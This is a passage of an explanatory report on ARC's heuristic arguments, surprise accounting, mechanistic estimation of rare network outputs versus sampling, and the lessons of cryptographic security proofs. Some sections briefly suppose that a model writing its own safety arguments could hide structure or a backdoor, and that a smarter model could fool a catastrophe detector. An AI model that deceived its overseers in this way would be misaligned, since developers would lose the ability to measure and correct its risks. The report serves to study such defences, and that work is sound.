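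This is appealing but hard to use in a search for a good estimator, because a program could recognise questions about its own future estimates and give the required answer as a special case, without reasoning any better elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues instead tried requiring the errors to average out over a specified collection of problems. They tested this on the expected product of several Gaussian variables, and proved that even a restricted kind of accurate estimator is #P-hard to compute, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. Nobody expects a fast method for that. The later paper clarified what a good estimator would be like but did not produce one.

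### Surprise accounting

Researchers need a way to tell good heuristic arguments from bad ones even without an ideal estimator. ARC proposes adding up how much an explanation assumes and how much it leaves unexplained, both measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate combines the two halves' outputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

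With no explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Listing all 256 outputs would account for every one of them, but it would not reduce the total surprise, because the list itself would contain 256 unexplained facts.

The first useful observation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Recording this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. The total is 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 107.25 bits.

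The next observation is a pattern in the NOT gates. Each of the 15 connections in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. For the eight connections from the inputs, exactly one of the two partners has a NOT gate. For the other seven, both have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits. Partner values at the first layer are therefore opposites, with a correlation of −1. With no pattern yet noticed in the AND and OR gates, the correlation halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits, which is only slightly less than without this observation.

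This becomes useful at the next step. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noting this for seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. "Not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half is now the negation of the top half. One of the two must be true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. This completes the explanation, which takes 23 bits in total.

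| What the explanation includes | Bits assumed | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof and the two before it are not, but the accounting puts all of them on one scale. This is an advantage over compact proofs, where it is hard to compare a short proof with a loose bound to a long proof with a tight bound.

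It also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR. These steps fixed exactly the 23 choices in the explanation, so there is no reason to expect a better one. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that nobody has yet explained, turns this into a criterion for "full understanding", which is that the total surprise should be no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

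Suppose someone generates 1,024 random networks and keeps the most accurate, which is 10 bits of optimisation. This selection can easily produce a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. If the network's accuracy still looks like a one-in-a-trillion coincidence (40 bits) under an explanation, the explanation has almost certainly missed something. Gradient descent does not pick from a list, so its optimisation is harder to measure in bits.

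The criterion addresses completeness more directly than explained variance does, because it specifies how much there is to explain. But it is hard to meet, and *AlgZoo* describes a shift of effort towards matching the accuracy of random sampling, which ARC generally considers easier. The accounting also depends on judgement. In the circuit example, ARC adds nothing to the count for noticing that the two halves have the same layout and use the same inputs. In a comment beneath ARC's post, someone writing about "our heuristic arguments" conceded that much of the accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

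### Approximating errors in Max-of-K

ARC has compared proofs and heuristic arguments on the Max-of-K network, for which the cubic proof guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, drafted a heuristic explanation that roughly follows that proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are, but doesn't say by how much.

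The earlier example of structureless noise shows why this should happen. In that example, 100 small leftover terms could overturn a right answer by all subtracting at once, and a proof has to allow for that case. A heuristic argument presumes that the signs are unrelated, so the answer is wrong only if the sum of the terms falls at least five standard deviations below zero, which happens about once in 3.5 million cases. Unlike the proof, the heuristic estimate does not allow for an unusual type of input on which the signs do line up.

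Interpretability researchers already reason this way. ARC gives the example of a circuit in an image network where a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later neuron. Researchers who study the connecting weights assume that no "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere cancels the signal. They could not prove this without examining the rest of the network, and few people would expect them to. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022) places heuristic arguments between interpretability and formal verification. A machine should be able to check a heuristic argument, and people need not understand it, but unlike a formal proof, it does not have to establish anything with certainty.

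### When someone leaves structure out

A heuristic argument can mislead by omission, whereas a proof is safe to accept even from someone untrustworthy, because anything left out can only weaken the bound. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each of which fails on one dangerous request in 1,000. With no known relation between them, the heuristic estimate is that both fail on one request in a million. If both rely on the same component inside the model, they may fail together, and the real figure could be as high as one in 1,000. A developer who knows about the shared component and doesn't disclose it gets an estimate up to a thousand times too low, without saying anything false.

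Selective disclosure can mislead an ideal estimator too. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and the estimator's default estimate is 0. Someone then proves the values of 200 terms, all of them +1. Without a reason to revise its estimate for the other 800 terms, the estimator raises its estimate of the sum to 200. Each argument is valid, but together they move the estimate away from the correct value of 0. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues omitted from their 2022 list the requirement that every argument should improve the estimate.

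The 2022 paper shows that letting an opponent present the missing terms can also fail. Suppose a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, so that they still sum to zero. Each argument reveals one term. After 50 arguments from each side, the optimist has added 100 and the pessimist has subtracted only 50, because each positive term is larger. If the sum is long enough, the debate will end well before the pessimist catches up.

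Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that anyone using an untrusted argument needs to know how its author chose it. They hope the worst cases arise only for badly behaved quantities like these sums. That hope is less reassuring in AI safety, because developers have money at stake and a model that writes its own safety arguments might have reasons to hide something. Surprise accounting would reveal a hidden relation that had already affected the observed behaviour, since some of that behaviour would remain surprising, but it would miss a backdoor that no test had triggered.

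ARC would prefer to start with a generic explanation that has many adjustable parameters, and use gradient descent to find the values with the lowest total surprise, rather than rely on an advocate. It expects to have to do this while the model itself is being trained, so that the explanation can account for how training shaped the model, including any backdoor it introduced. Unlike an advocate, a fixed search procedure would not leave things out deliberately, although it may still miss them.

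## Can heuristic arguments be checked by experiment?

A heuristic argument about a network produces a numerical estimate, which researchers can compare with the network's behavior. They also have to decide how close the two should be. For years the Alignment Research Center had no fixed standard for this. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) supplies one: an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

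### Estimating rare events

ARC's interest in sampling comes from a plan for preventing catastrophic behaviour. Developers would build a detector, perhaps out of other AI systems, that flags catastrophic outputs. They would search for the kinds of input most likely to trigger it, and train the model to behave better on them. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, a problem ARC hopes to solve separately. But even with a perfect detector, developers would have to measure how often the model triggers it. If that happens once in a billion inputs, they would need to run about a billion inputs to see it once.

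Knowing the structure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in all. As with the two safeguards that shared a component, the estimate would be far too low if the conditions tended to occur together.

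ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small transformer language models, in work that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published in 2025. Methods that used the network's internals did better than naive sampling, according to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*. But the method inspired by heuristic explanations did no better than red-teaming, or searching for inputs that produce the rare behaviour, according to a summary of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*. This was a modest result because developers already red-team their models, and it left open whether the method would help where red-teaming is insufficient even in theory. ARC then moved to simpler networks and a more general target.

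### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling gets more accurate only slowly. If a network's output has variance V, the average of N runs has an expected squared error of V/N. Reducing the error to ε standard deviations of the output therefore takes about 1/ε² runs, which is 10,000 runs for ε = 0.01 and a million for ε = 0.001.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do as well as sampling. ARC splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. For example, c might be the beginning of a prompt and x the rest. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all x for a given c.

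1. For every network architecture M, there is an estimator G.

2. For every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ.

3. For every tolerance ε, G takes θ, π, c and ε and finishes in the time needed for about 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.

4. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling:

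E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

5. G is mechanistic.

Researchers must finalize the estimator before they see the weights, so that they can't design it around one network. Only the explanation may depend on the weights.

ARC's first version had no context, so the explanation could state the network's average output without describing how the network works, and the estimator could repeat it. With a random context, this shortcut would require a separate answer for each possible context. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, far more than an explanation roughly as long as the weights could list. An explanation that gives good estimates for most contexts presumably has to describe how the network works.

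ARC expects heuristic explanations to be written in a formal language for a program to use, so people don't have to be able to understand them. It thinks they may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Most interpretability researchers want a partial account that people can follow, so the two kinds of explanation could look very different.

The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a crude argument gives an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should keep the estimate of 0 for every input it hasn't checked, so its answer should be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. ARC believes that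 if the network outputs 1 on every input, there is a short explanation for this, but the estimator can't answer 1 without that explanation.

This would be a foolish way to do statistics, but it requires an explanation to include the cause of the 100 identical outputs, which sampling doesn't reveal.

Without a definition of "mechanistic", however, nobody can prove or strictly refute the principle. ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. That may be enough inside ARC, but outsiders could not always tell whether a method that beat sampling confirmed the principle.

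ARC believes the principle because large discrepancies need causes. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap of that size can't be a coincidence, so the circuit must have structure that causes it. Several gates might use the same inputs, and an explanation can include that fact. Or only ten of the bits might matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the explanation is a list of the ten bits, and the estimator checks the combinations.

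If the estimator can check only 512 of them in the time allowed, its error will be only somewhat smaller than sampling error. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, but it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* goes further and makes what it calls a bold conjecture, that mechanistic methods can match any estimation procedure if they are given a record of how the weights were selected. If this is true, researchers could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of different strategies, without having the networks play.

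### Random networks

ARC started with problems that need no explanation because everything in them is random. It reports matching sampling on a few purely mathematical ones, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In 2026 it published results for MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The estimator estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. It uses cumulant propagation, which passes averages, covariances and higher-order relations from layer to layer.

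Each of the n neurons in a layer has n weights, so running one input through a layer takes about n² multiplications. For a fixed number of layers, sampling to within an error of ε therefore takes time of order n²/ε². ARC proved that its best method takes time of order n/ε². At a width of 256, it would be 256 times faster if constant factors were equal, but these estimates ignore those factors, which may be large. The proof also applies only when the error is fairly small (ε² at most of order 1/n²) and the activation functions are polynomials, whereas ARC's experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

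In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center checked its estimates by running about 17 billion inputs through the networks. At width 256, its best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With four layers, they sometimes matched sampling's error using less than a hundredth of the operations. Sampling methods with more evenly spread inputs narrowed the gap, but improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

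Trying to beat sampling also led ARC to correct its method. In a wide random network, two different neurons have a small covariance, so the calculation can drop terms that contain high powers of it. A neuron's covariance with itself is not small, so dropping the same terms there causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. After ARC treated these cases separately, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. With K = 3, doubling the width cut the squared error roughly eightfold. ARC says it found these corrections only because its goal was to outperform sampling.

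The result for rare outputs is more relevant to safety. ARC changed the networks so that each final neuron gave 1 if its value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. It then compared its method with 5,695 random samples, which take about as many operations. Finding one case of an event with a probability of one in 570,000 would take, on average, a hundred times that many samples. For such an event, sampling would find no cases about 99% of the time and would otherwise overestimate the probability at least a hundredfold. Its typical error would be around ten times the true probability, so guessing zero would be better. ARC's method had an error of less than 30% for events this rare, and it beat the alternatives until finding one case would take nearly 10,000 times as many samples as were used.

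But these networks are untrained, so they contain no goals, skills or hidden triggers to find. Random weights keep the values in each layer close to a bell curve, and ARC's method tracks only the simplest departures from it. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and the method would miss them. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, updating an explanation as the network learns, to be much harder. The method also assumes that the inputs follow a known formula, and nobody has one for human-written text.

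The method works less well in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers of width 256, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC conjectures that for L layers of width n the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, so doubling the depth could multiply the error by eight when K = 3. Widening the network would restore the method's advantage, but at any given width there may be a depth at which sampling does better.

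ARC's programs often take longer to run than sampling, even when they use fewer operations, because steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the running time. ARC has made no serious attempt to speed up the programs and thinks that more engineering would solve the problem, which is plausible but untested.

ARC also used the method to train a small random network to imitate a larger one, adjusting the small network's weights to reduce the mechanistic estimate of the error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. ARC suggests that the estimates may become less reliable as soon as the weights are no longer random.

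### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these results. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The score is the squared error, reduced if the program uses fewer operations than allowed. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

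In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods instead tended to be variations of sampling. When the second phase opened, AIcrowd was still re-evaluating first-phase entries and had not announced final results. The organisers have since made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This is a reasonable way to encourage new algorithms, but if a mechanistic method wins the second phase, that would be evidence only about networks whose shape favours such methods. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

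*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the most detailed account so far, though it is unofficial. A participant wrote it, using a language model to help summarise what other entrants had posted. Many strong entries ran the network on a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of these entries, which scored 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference, partly because it used less than the full budget.

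Mechanistic methods improved too. On 30 test networks, one team's estimator had 77% less error than a version of ARC's algorithm, but still nearly eight times as much as the fixed-input method. In a separate entry, the same team used a mechanistic calculation partway through the network to correct a sampled answer, which reduced the error by about 18%.

jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at different widths and depths. The two were about equal at the size used in the first phase. At a width of 1,024, the analytic method stayed ahead to a depth of at least 48 layers, so the second phase falls well within the range where it beats plain sampling. It still has to beat the better kinds of sampling. The rankings are also hard to interpret, because AIcrowd removed two entries whose accuracy no published technique could explain, and the method behind the new leader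 was still unpublished in August.

The fixed-input entries show why the missing definition matters. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC warns that the rule is not entirely correct. A method that uses a fixed list of inputs satisfies the rule, but it still assumes that those inputs represent all the others. It would also use the same list for any network of that size, so it does not explain why a network behaves as it does. The method should not count as mechanistic under ARC's fuller description.

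The first phase does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only claims that an adequate method exists. It is some evidence against the broader conjecture about matching any procedure, because many people worked on the problem with extensive help from AI and their best methods were still variations of sampling.

### AlgZoo

Experiments on random networks test whether a method can work without an explanation. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* collection are trained, and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read one number at a time and update a list of activations called the hidden state. At the end they score each position and choose the one with the highest score.

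The smallest model has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The Alignment Research Center uses the weights to explain this error rate as follows.

1. The difference between the network's two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. If it is positive, the network picks x₁ as the smaller number.

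2. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁).

3. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly.

4. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There a₀ and a₁ should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

Suppose a₀ is 1.0005 and a₁ is 1. For the inputs 1 and 1.0002, the difference is 0.0003, so the network wrongly picks 1.0002 as the smaller number. Such errors happen only in a thin sliver beside the line x₀ = x₁. The sliver takes up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about one part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This estimate took only a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

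ARC then used surprise accounting to judge whether the explanation was complete. Checking the signs of ten parameters and the sizes of four took 14 bits. Finding which of a₀ and a₁ was larger took 4 bits in total for the four easy regions, and finding that they nearly matched took 11 bits for each of the other two. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But nobody has measured how much optimisation training supplied, so the judgement is partly a guess.

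The next model has 32 parameters, 22 more than the previous one, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so instead of checking them one by one again, ARC looked for approximate symmetries that let one check cover several regions. The resulting estimate only roughly matches the efficiency of sampling, whereas the estimate for the previous model was decisively better than sampling. ARC says that it "more-or-less" understands the 32-parameter model.

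The third model has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can't explain it fully but has found some recognisable parts. One of its 16 hidden neurons approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more combine these to compute other maxima that leave out one number. Such maxima are useful for the task because the lowest of them is the second-largest number. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9, and the second-largest number is 7.

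ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 neurons and does not correspond to most of the trained network. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected and still unexplained. ARC has also not worked out how the approximations for the first five affect the final answer. It therefore has a plausible explanation of part of the trained network but no good estimate of the network's accuracy. Researchers would probably have the same problem with many published circuits if they had to predict a number from them.

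Sampling this model takes very little compute. One run takes about 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about 3 million and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would still regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this model as a "major research breakthrough", and has offered the problem to other researchers as an open challenge.

### What an experiment can refute

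These experiments can refute a particular estimator, however convincing the argument behind it. The estimator fails if its average error is larger than that of sampling with the same amount of compute. The average has to cover many networks, because a single estimate can be close by chance. For example, a program that answered "95%" for every network would appear very accurate on the 432-parameter model. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many altered copies.

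The matching sampling principle itself is much harder to refute, because someone might always find a better estimator. Repeated failure on a network of 432 parameters should still make people less confident in it, since the models ARC worries about are many millions of times larger.

An estimator that succeeds on average may still be wrong about the network a developer wants to release. With random sampling, the error bound applies to that specific network, because the only randomness is in the tester's choice of inputs. ARC's theorem about random networks instead bounds the error averaged over possible weights. Suppose an estimator is off by 0.1 percentage points on 9,999 networks and by 5 points on another. Its root-mean-square error over all 10,000 is about 0.11 points, but the last network could fail on 5% of inputs when its estimated failure rate is zero. The matching sampling principle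 covers every setting of the weights, but it averages over contexts, so the estimator could still be wrong about a network in a particular context.

The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable if a fixed procedure produces the explanation during training and the resulting estimates are accurate on average.

Estimates for rare events are the hardest to test. Researchers need the true value to check an estimate against, and ARC got it for the random networks from 17 billion runs. That many runs is enough to confirm a probability of one in a million, but would almost certainly include no case of an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers can therefore check the method only on events common enough to show up in sampling, and would have to trust it on the rarer ones for which they need it.

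## What does cryptography show about relying on arguments that are not proofs?

Cryptographers also have to trust estimates for events that are too rare to observe. Nobody has proved that an attacker has less than one chance in 2¹²⁸ of forging a digital signature under the schemes in everyday use, and no experiment could confirm it. Banks and governments rely on these schemes anyway. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have argued about what justifies this reliance, and about what a security proof is worth when one of its assumptions is known to be false.

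### What stands behind a digital signature

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A scheme called full domain hash needs a function f that anyone can compute but only the key holder can undo, such as the RSA function. The scheme also needs a hash function h, a public program that turns a message of any length into a random-looking number of fixed length. To sign a message m, the key holder computes the signature s = f⁻¹(h(m)). Anyone can then check that f(s) = h(m).

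Confidence in the scheme starts with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Here the problem is to undo f on a given number y without the key. If researchers who want to undo f had a program that forges signatures, they could run the program and answer its queries themselves.

1. Whenever the forger asks for the hash of a message, they pick a random number x and answer f(x). The forger can't tell this from a random number. It also makes x a valid signature on that message, which they can supply if the forger asks for one.

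2. For one message, picked at random, they answer y instead.

3. If the forger later forges a signature on that message, the forgery is a number s with f(s) = y, so they have undone f.

If the forger makes q hash queries, the researchers pick the right message about once in q attempts. They can therefore use a forger that takes time t to undo f in time of order tq (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*).

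That factor of q matters in practice. If undoing f takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps and the forger can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, the proof guarantees only that forging takes about 2⁶⁸ steps, which a large computing cluster could manage. A later proof for RSA replaced q with the number of genuine signatures the forger can obtain. With 2³⁰ signatures, the guarantee rises to about 2⁹⁸ steps.

Some security proofs give no guarantee for any specific key size. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS proved only that forging a signature becomes hard as keys grow, and they chose a key size at which they expected forgery to take 2¹²⁸ steps. In 2019, Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ steps, about nine billion times fewer, without contradicting the proof.

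A reduction also can't show that the underlying problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes list about ten assumptions that security proofs relied on and that researchers later refuted or seriously weakened. In one case, an encryption scheme's designers claimed that an attack would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps, but other researchers recovered the secret key in 5 minutes for one choice of settings and 30 minutes for another.

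The evidence for such assumptions is mostly that capable people have tried to refute them and failed. Koblitz and Menezes attribute confidence in well-chosen elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use, to three decades of work on possible attacks. But failed attacks are evidence only if people have seriously tried, and they may have little reason to. If an analyst solves an obscure problem that appears in one scheme's proof, the scheme itself may survive and its designers may publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, in which case the analyst's work will have been for nothing.

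### Random oracles and real hash functions

The reduction above has another weakness. The researchers made up the hash values as they went along, which nobody can do with a real hash function, so the proof applies to an idealised one. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, turned this idealisation into a general method. Designers treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that everyone, including the attacker, can query. It answers each new query with a fresh random number and gives the same answer to repeated queries. The designers prove their scheme secure with the oracle, then replace the oracle with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway stress that this last step is "heuristic in nature".

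Suppose, for example, that an attacker wants a collision, two messages with the same hash. This would be useful because a signature on one message would also be valid for the other. An attacker who makes q queries gets q(q − 1)/2 pairs of answers. If the answers are n bits long, each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance of at least one match is no more than the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most about

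q² / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

With 2⁶⁴ queries and 256-bit answers, this is 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁷ = 2⁻¹²⁹, or about one in 7 × 10³⁸.

This is a theorem about random oracles, but a real hash function is a short, public, deterministic program. It has more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist, and so must a very short program that prints one. Collision resistance therefore depends on whether anyone can find such a program. The calculation covers attackers who treat the hash function as a black box, but not those who study how it works.

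Bellare and Rogaway gave two examples of how MD5, a hash function of the time with 128-bit outputs, differs from a random oracle. First, someone who knows only a message's length and its MD5 hash can calculate the hash of certain longer messages that begin with it. This would be impossible with a random oracle, so a system that authenticates messages by hashing a secret key followed by the message is safe with the oracle but not with MD5. Second, den Boer and Bosselaers had found a way to produce collisions in the inner step that MD5 repeats, much faster than the order of 2⁶⁴ queries needed for a random function with outputs of that length. Bellare and Rogaway therefore recommended modified versions, such as one that keeps only part of the output.

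They defended their method as an improvement on the usual practice, in which designers proposed a scheme, waited for someone to break it, repaired it and repeated the process. A lecture note, *The Random Oracle Model -- What Does It Mean?*, describes the method as protecting against "hash-generic" attacks, which don't depend on how the hash function computes its answers.

### The dispute over random oracles

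Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) showed in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* that a scheme with a security proof in the random oracle model can still have a structural flaw. Many people had thought such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

The first example is a deliberately silly protocol. Suppose designers plan to replace the random oracle with the hash function h. A participant sends every message m it receives to the oracle, and reveals its secret if the answer equals h(m). A random oracle would almost never give that answer, so the protocol is secure in the random oracle model. Once the designers replace the oracle with h, the answer always equals h(m), and the participant reveals its secret to anyone who sends it a message.

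It doesn't help either to design the protocol first and then choose the hash function at random from a large family, even though this stops anyone from building the chosen function into the protocol. Roughly, a protocol can treat incoming messages as descriptions of functions, and misbehave if the described function gives the same answer as the oracle. An attacker then sends a description of the chosen hash function. Canetti and colleagues could use this technique to modify practically any scheme so that it stayed just as secure in the model but was insecure with every real hash function.

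The three authors disagreed about the implications and published separate conclusions. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction. The reduction in a proof is supposed to show that breaking the scheme would solve a hard problem, but he pointed out that this might not hold when the scheme uses a real hash function. Goldreich would use the model only as a sanity check. He thought designers should drop a scheme that fails it, but shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that the scheme is secure. Halevi preferred that standards use schemes with proofs in the model over schemes without them, because the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks.

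Halevi also wanted to know why the method seemed to work so well, since luck was not a satisfying answer. Attacks might exist that nobody had found yet, though each year without one would make this less likely. Or the published schemes might share some unidentified feature that made the method sound for them.

Koblitz and Menezes, better known as critics of security proofs, defended random oracles in *The Random Oracle Model* (2015). They argued that there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicated a real-world weakness. Schemes designed to avoid random oracles were sometimes worse. For example, one variant of RSA signatures has a proof that doesn't use random oracles, but it lets an attacker pass off someone else's signature as their own. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent don't allow this.

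Their defence relied on the known failures all being contrived. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov made that harder to maintain with an attack on a widely studied proof system. The system lets one computer, the prover, convince another, the checker, that it ran a program correctly. In the original version, the checker asks unpredictable questions. The Fiat–Shamir transformation makes this exchange unnecessary by having the prover derive the questions from a hash of its own earlier messages. This is secure with a random oracle, but with a real hash function, a cheating prover can design a program that contains the hash function and use it to prove a false statement about the program's output.

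Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) uses the result to argue that ideal models can inspire confidence in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situation only slightly less weird than earlier ones and still "highly contrived", and doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. The two assessments are compatible. The attack needs a specially built program, so the danger is greatest where the person under suspicion also supplies it. But the proof system, unlike the schemes of Canetti and colleagues, was not designed to fail.

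### Proofs that failed

In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often misleads people about security. They prefer to call these proofs "arguments", because nobody expects even a convincing argument to be certain. Their later survey divides a proof of security into a description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker, the assumptions and the proof itself, and finds failures in all four.

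The proof itself can be wrong, as it was for OCB2, an encryption method that also lets the recipient detect tampering. OCB2 dates from 2004 and became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) write in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that people widely believed it was secure because of its proofs, and they present a practical way to forge messages. Their original attack did not break the secrecy of the encryption, but several groups soon showed that an active attacker could also recover the full text of messages.

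The cause was an oversight. OCB2 uses a component that is secure only under certain technical restrictions, and Inoue, Iwata and colleagues found in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019) that OCB2 does not always satisfy them. They could repair the scheme, and their attacks didn't work on the related schemes OCB1 and OCB3. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) still called the story "terrifying" because the scheme had a proof, was a current standard and had been public for 14 years.

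Koblitz and Menezes list ten major proofs that contained errors. Going by the publication dates in their list, about six years passed on average before someone explained the mistake. Seven of the ten had appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's leading conferences. Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish quickly and the custom of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. An error doesn't always lead to an attack, and researchers later repaired some of these proofs, but Koblitz and Menezes advise people to assume the worst until a proof has been repaired.

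A proof can also be valid for a scheme that differs from the one in use. When two Bluetooth devices connect, each can display a six-digit number for their owner to compare. In 2009, Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. In his version, the number depended on all the data the devices had exchanged to set up their key, but in real Bluetooth it depended on only part of that data. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could alter the rest unnoticed and would then learn the secret key a quarter of the time.

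Definitions of the attacker can also be too narrow. Halevi and Krawczyk proved that a password login method was secure, but their definition considered only one user. Boyarsky showed that in some versions of the method, an attacker could learn that user's password by posing as a second user.

Computer-checked proofs may reduce errors of reasoning, but they don't solve these other problems. Researchers had used both hand analysis and automated tools to study one way of connecting in TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects web traffic. But in 2019, Drucker and Gueron found an attack that could mislead a client about whom it was communicating with. They warned that such tools can give wrong results if the model leaves out an assumption. Compact proofs of a neural network's behaviour face the same risk, since a program can check the proof but not whether the theorem covers what people care about.

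### An assumption that failed

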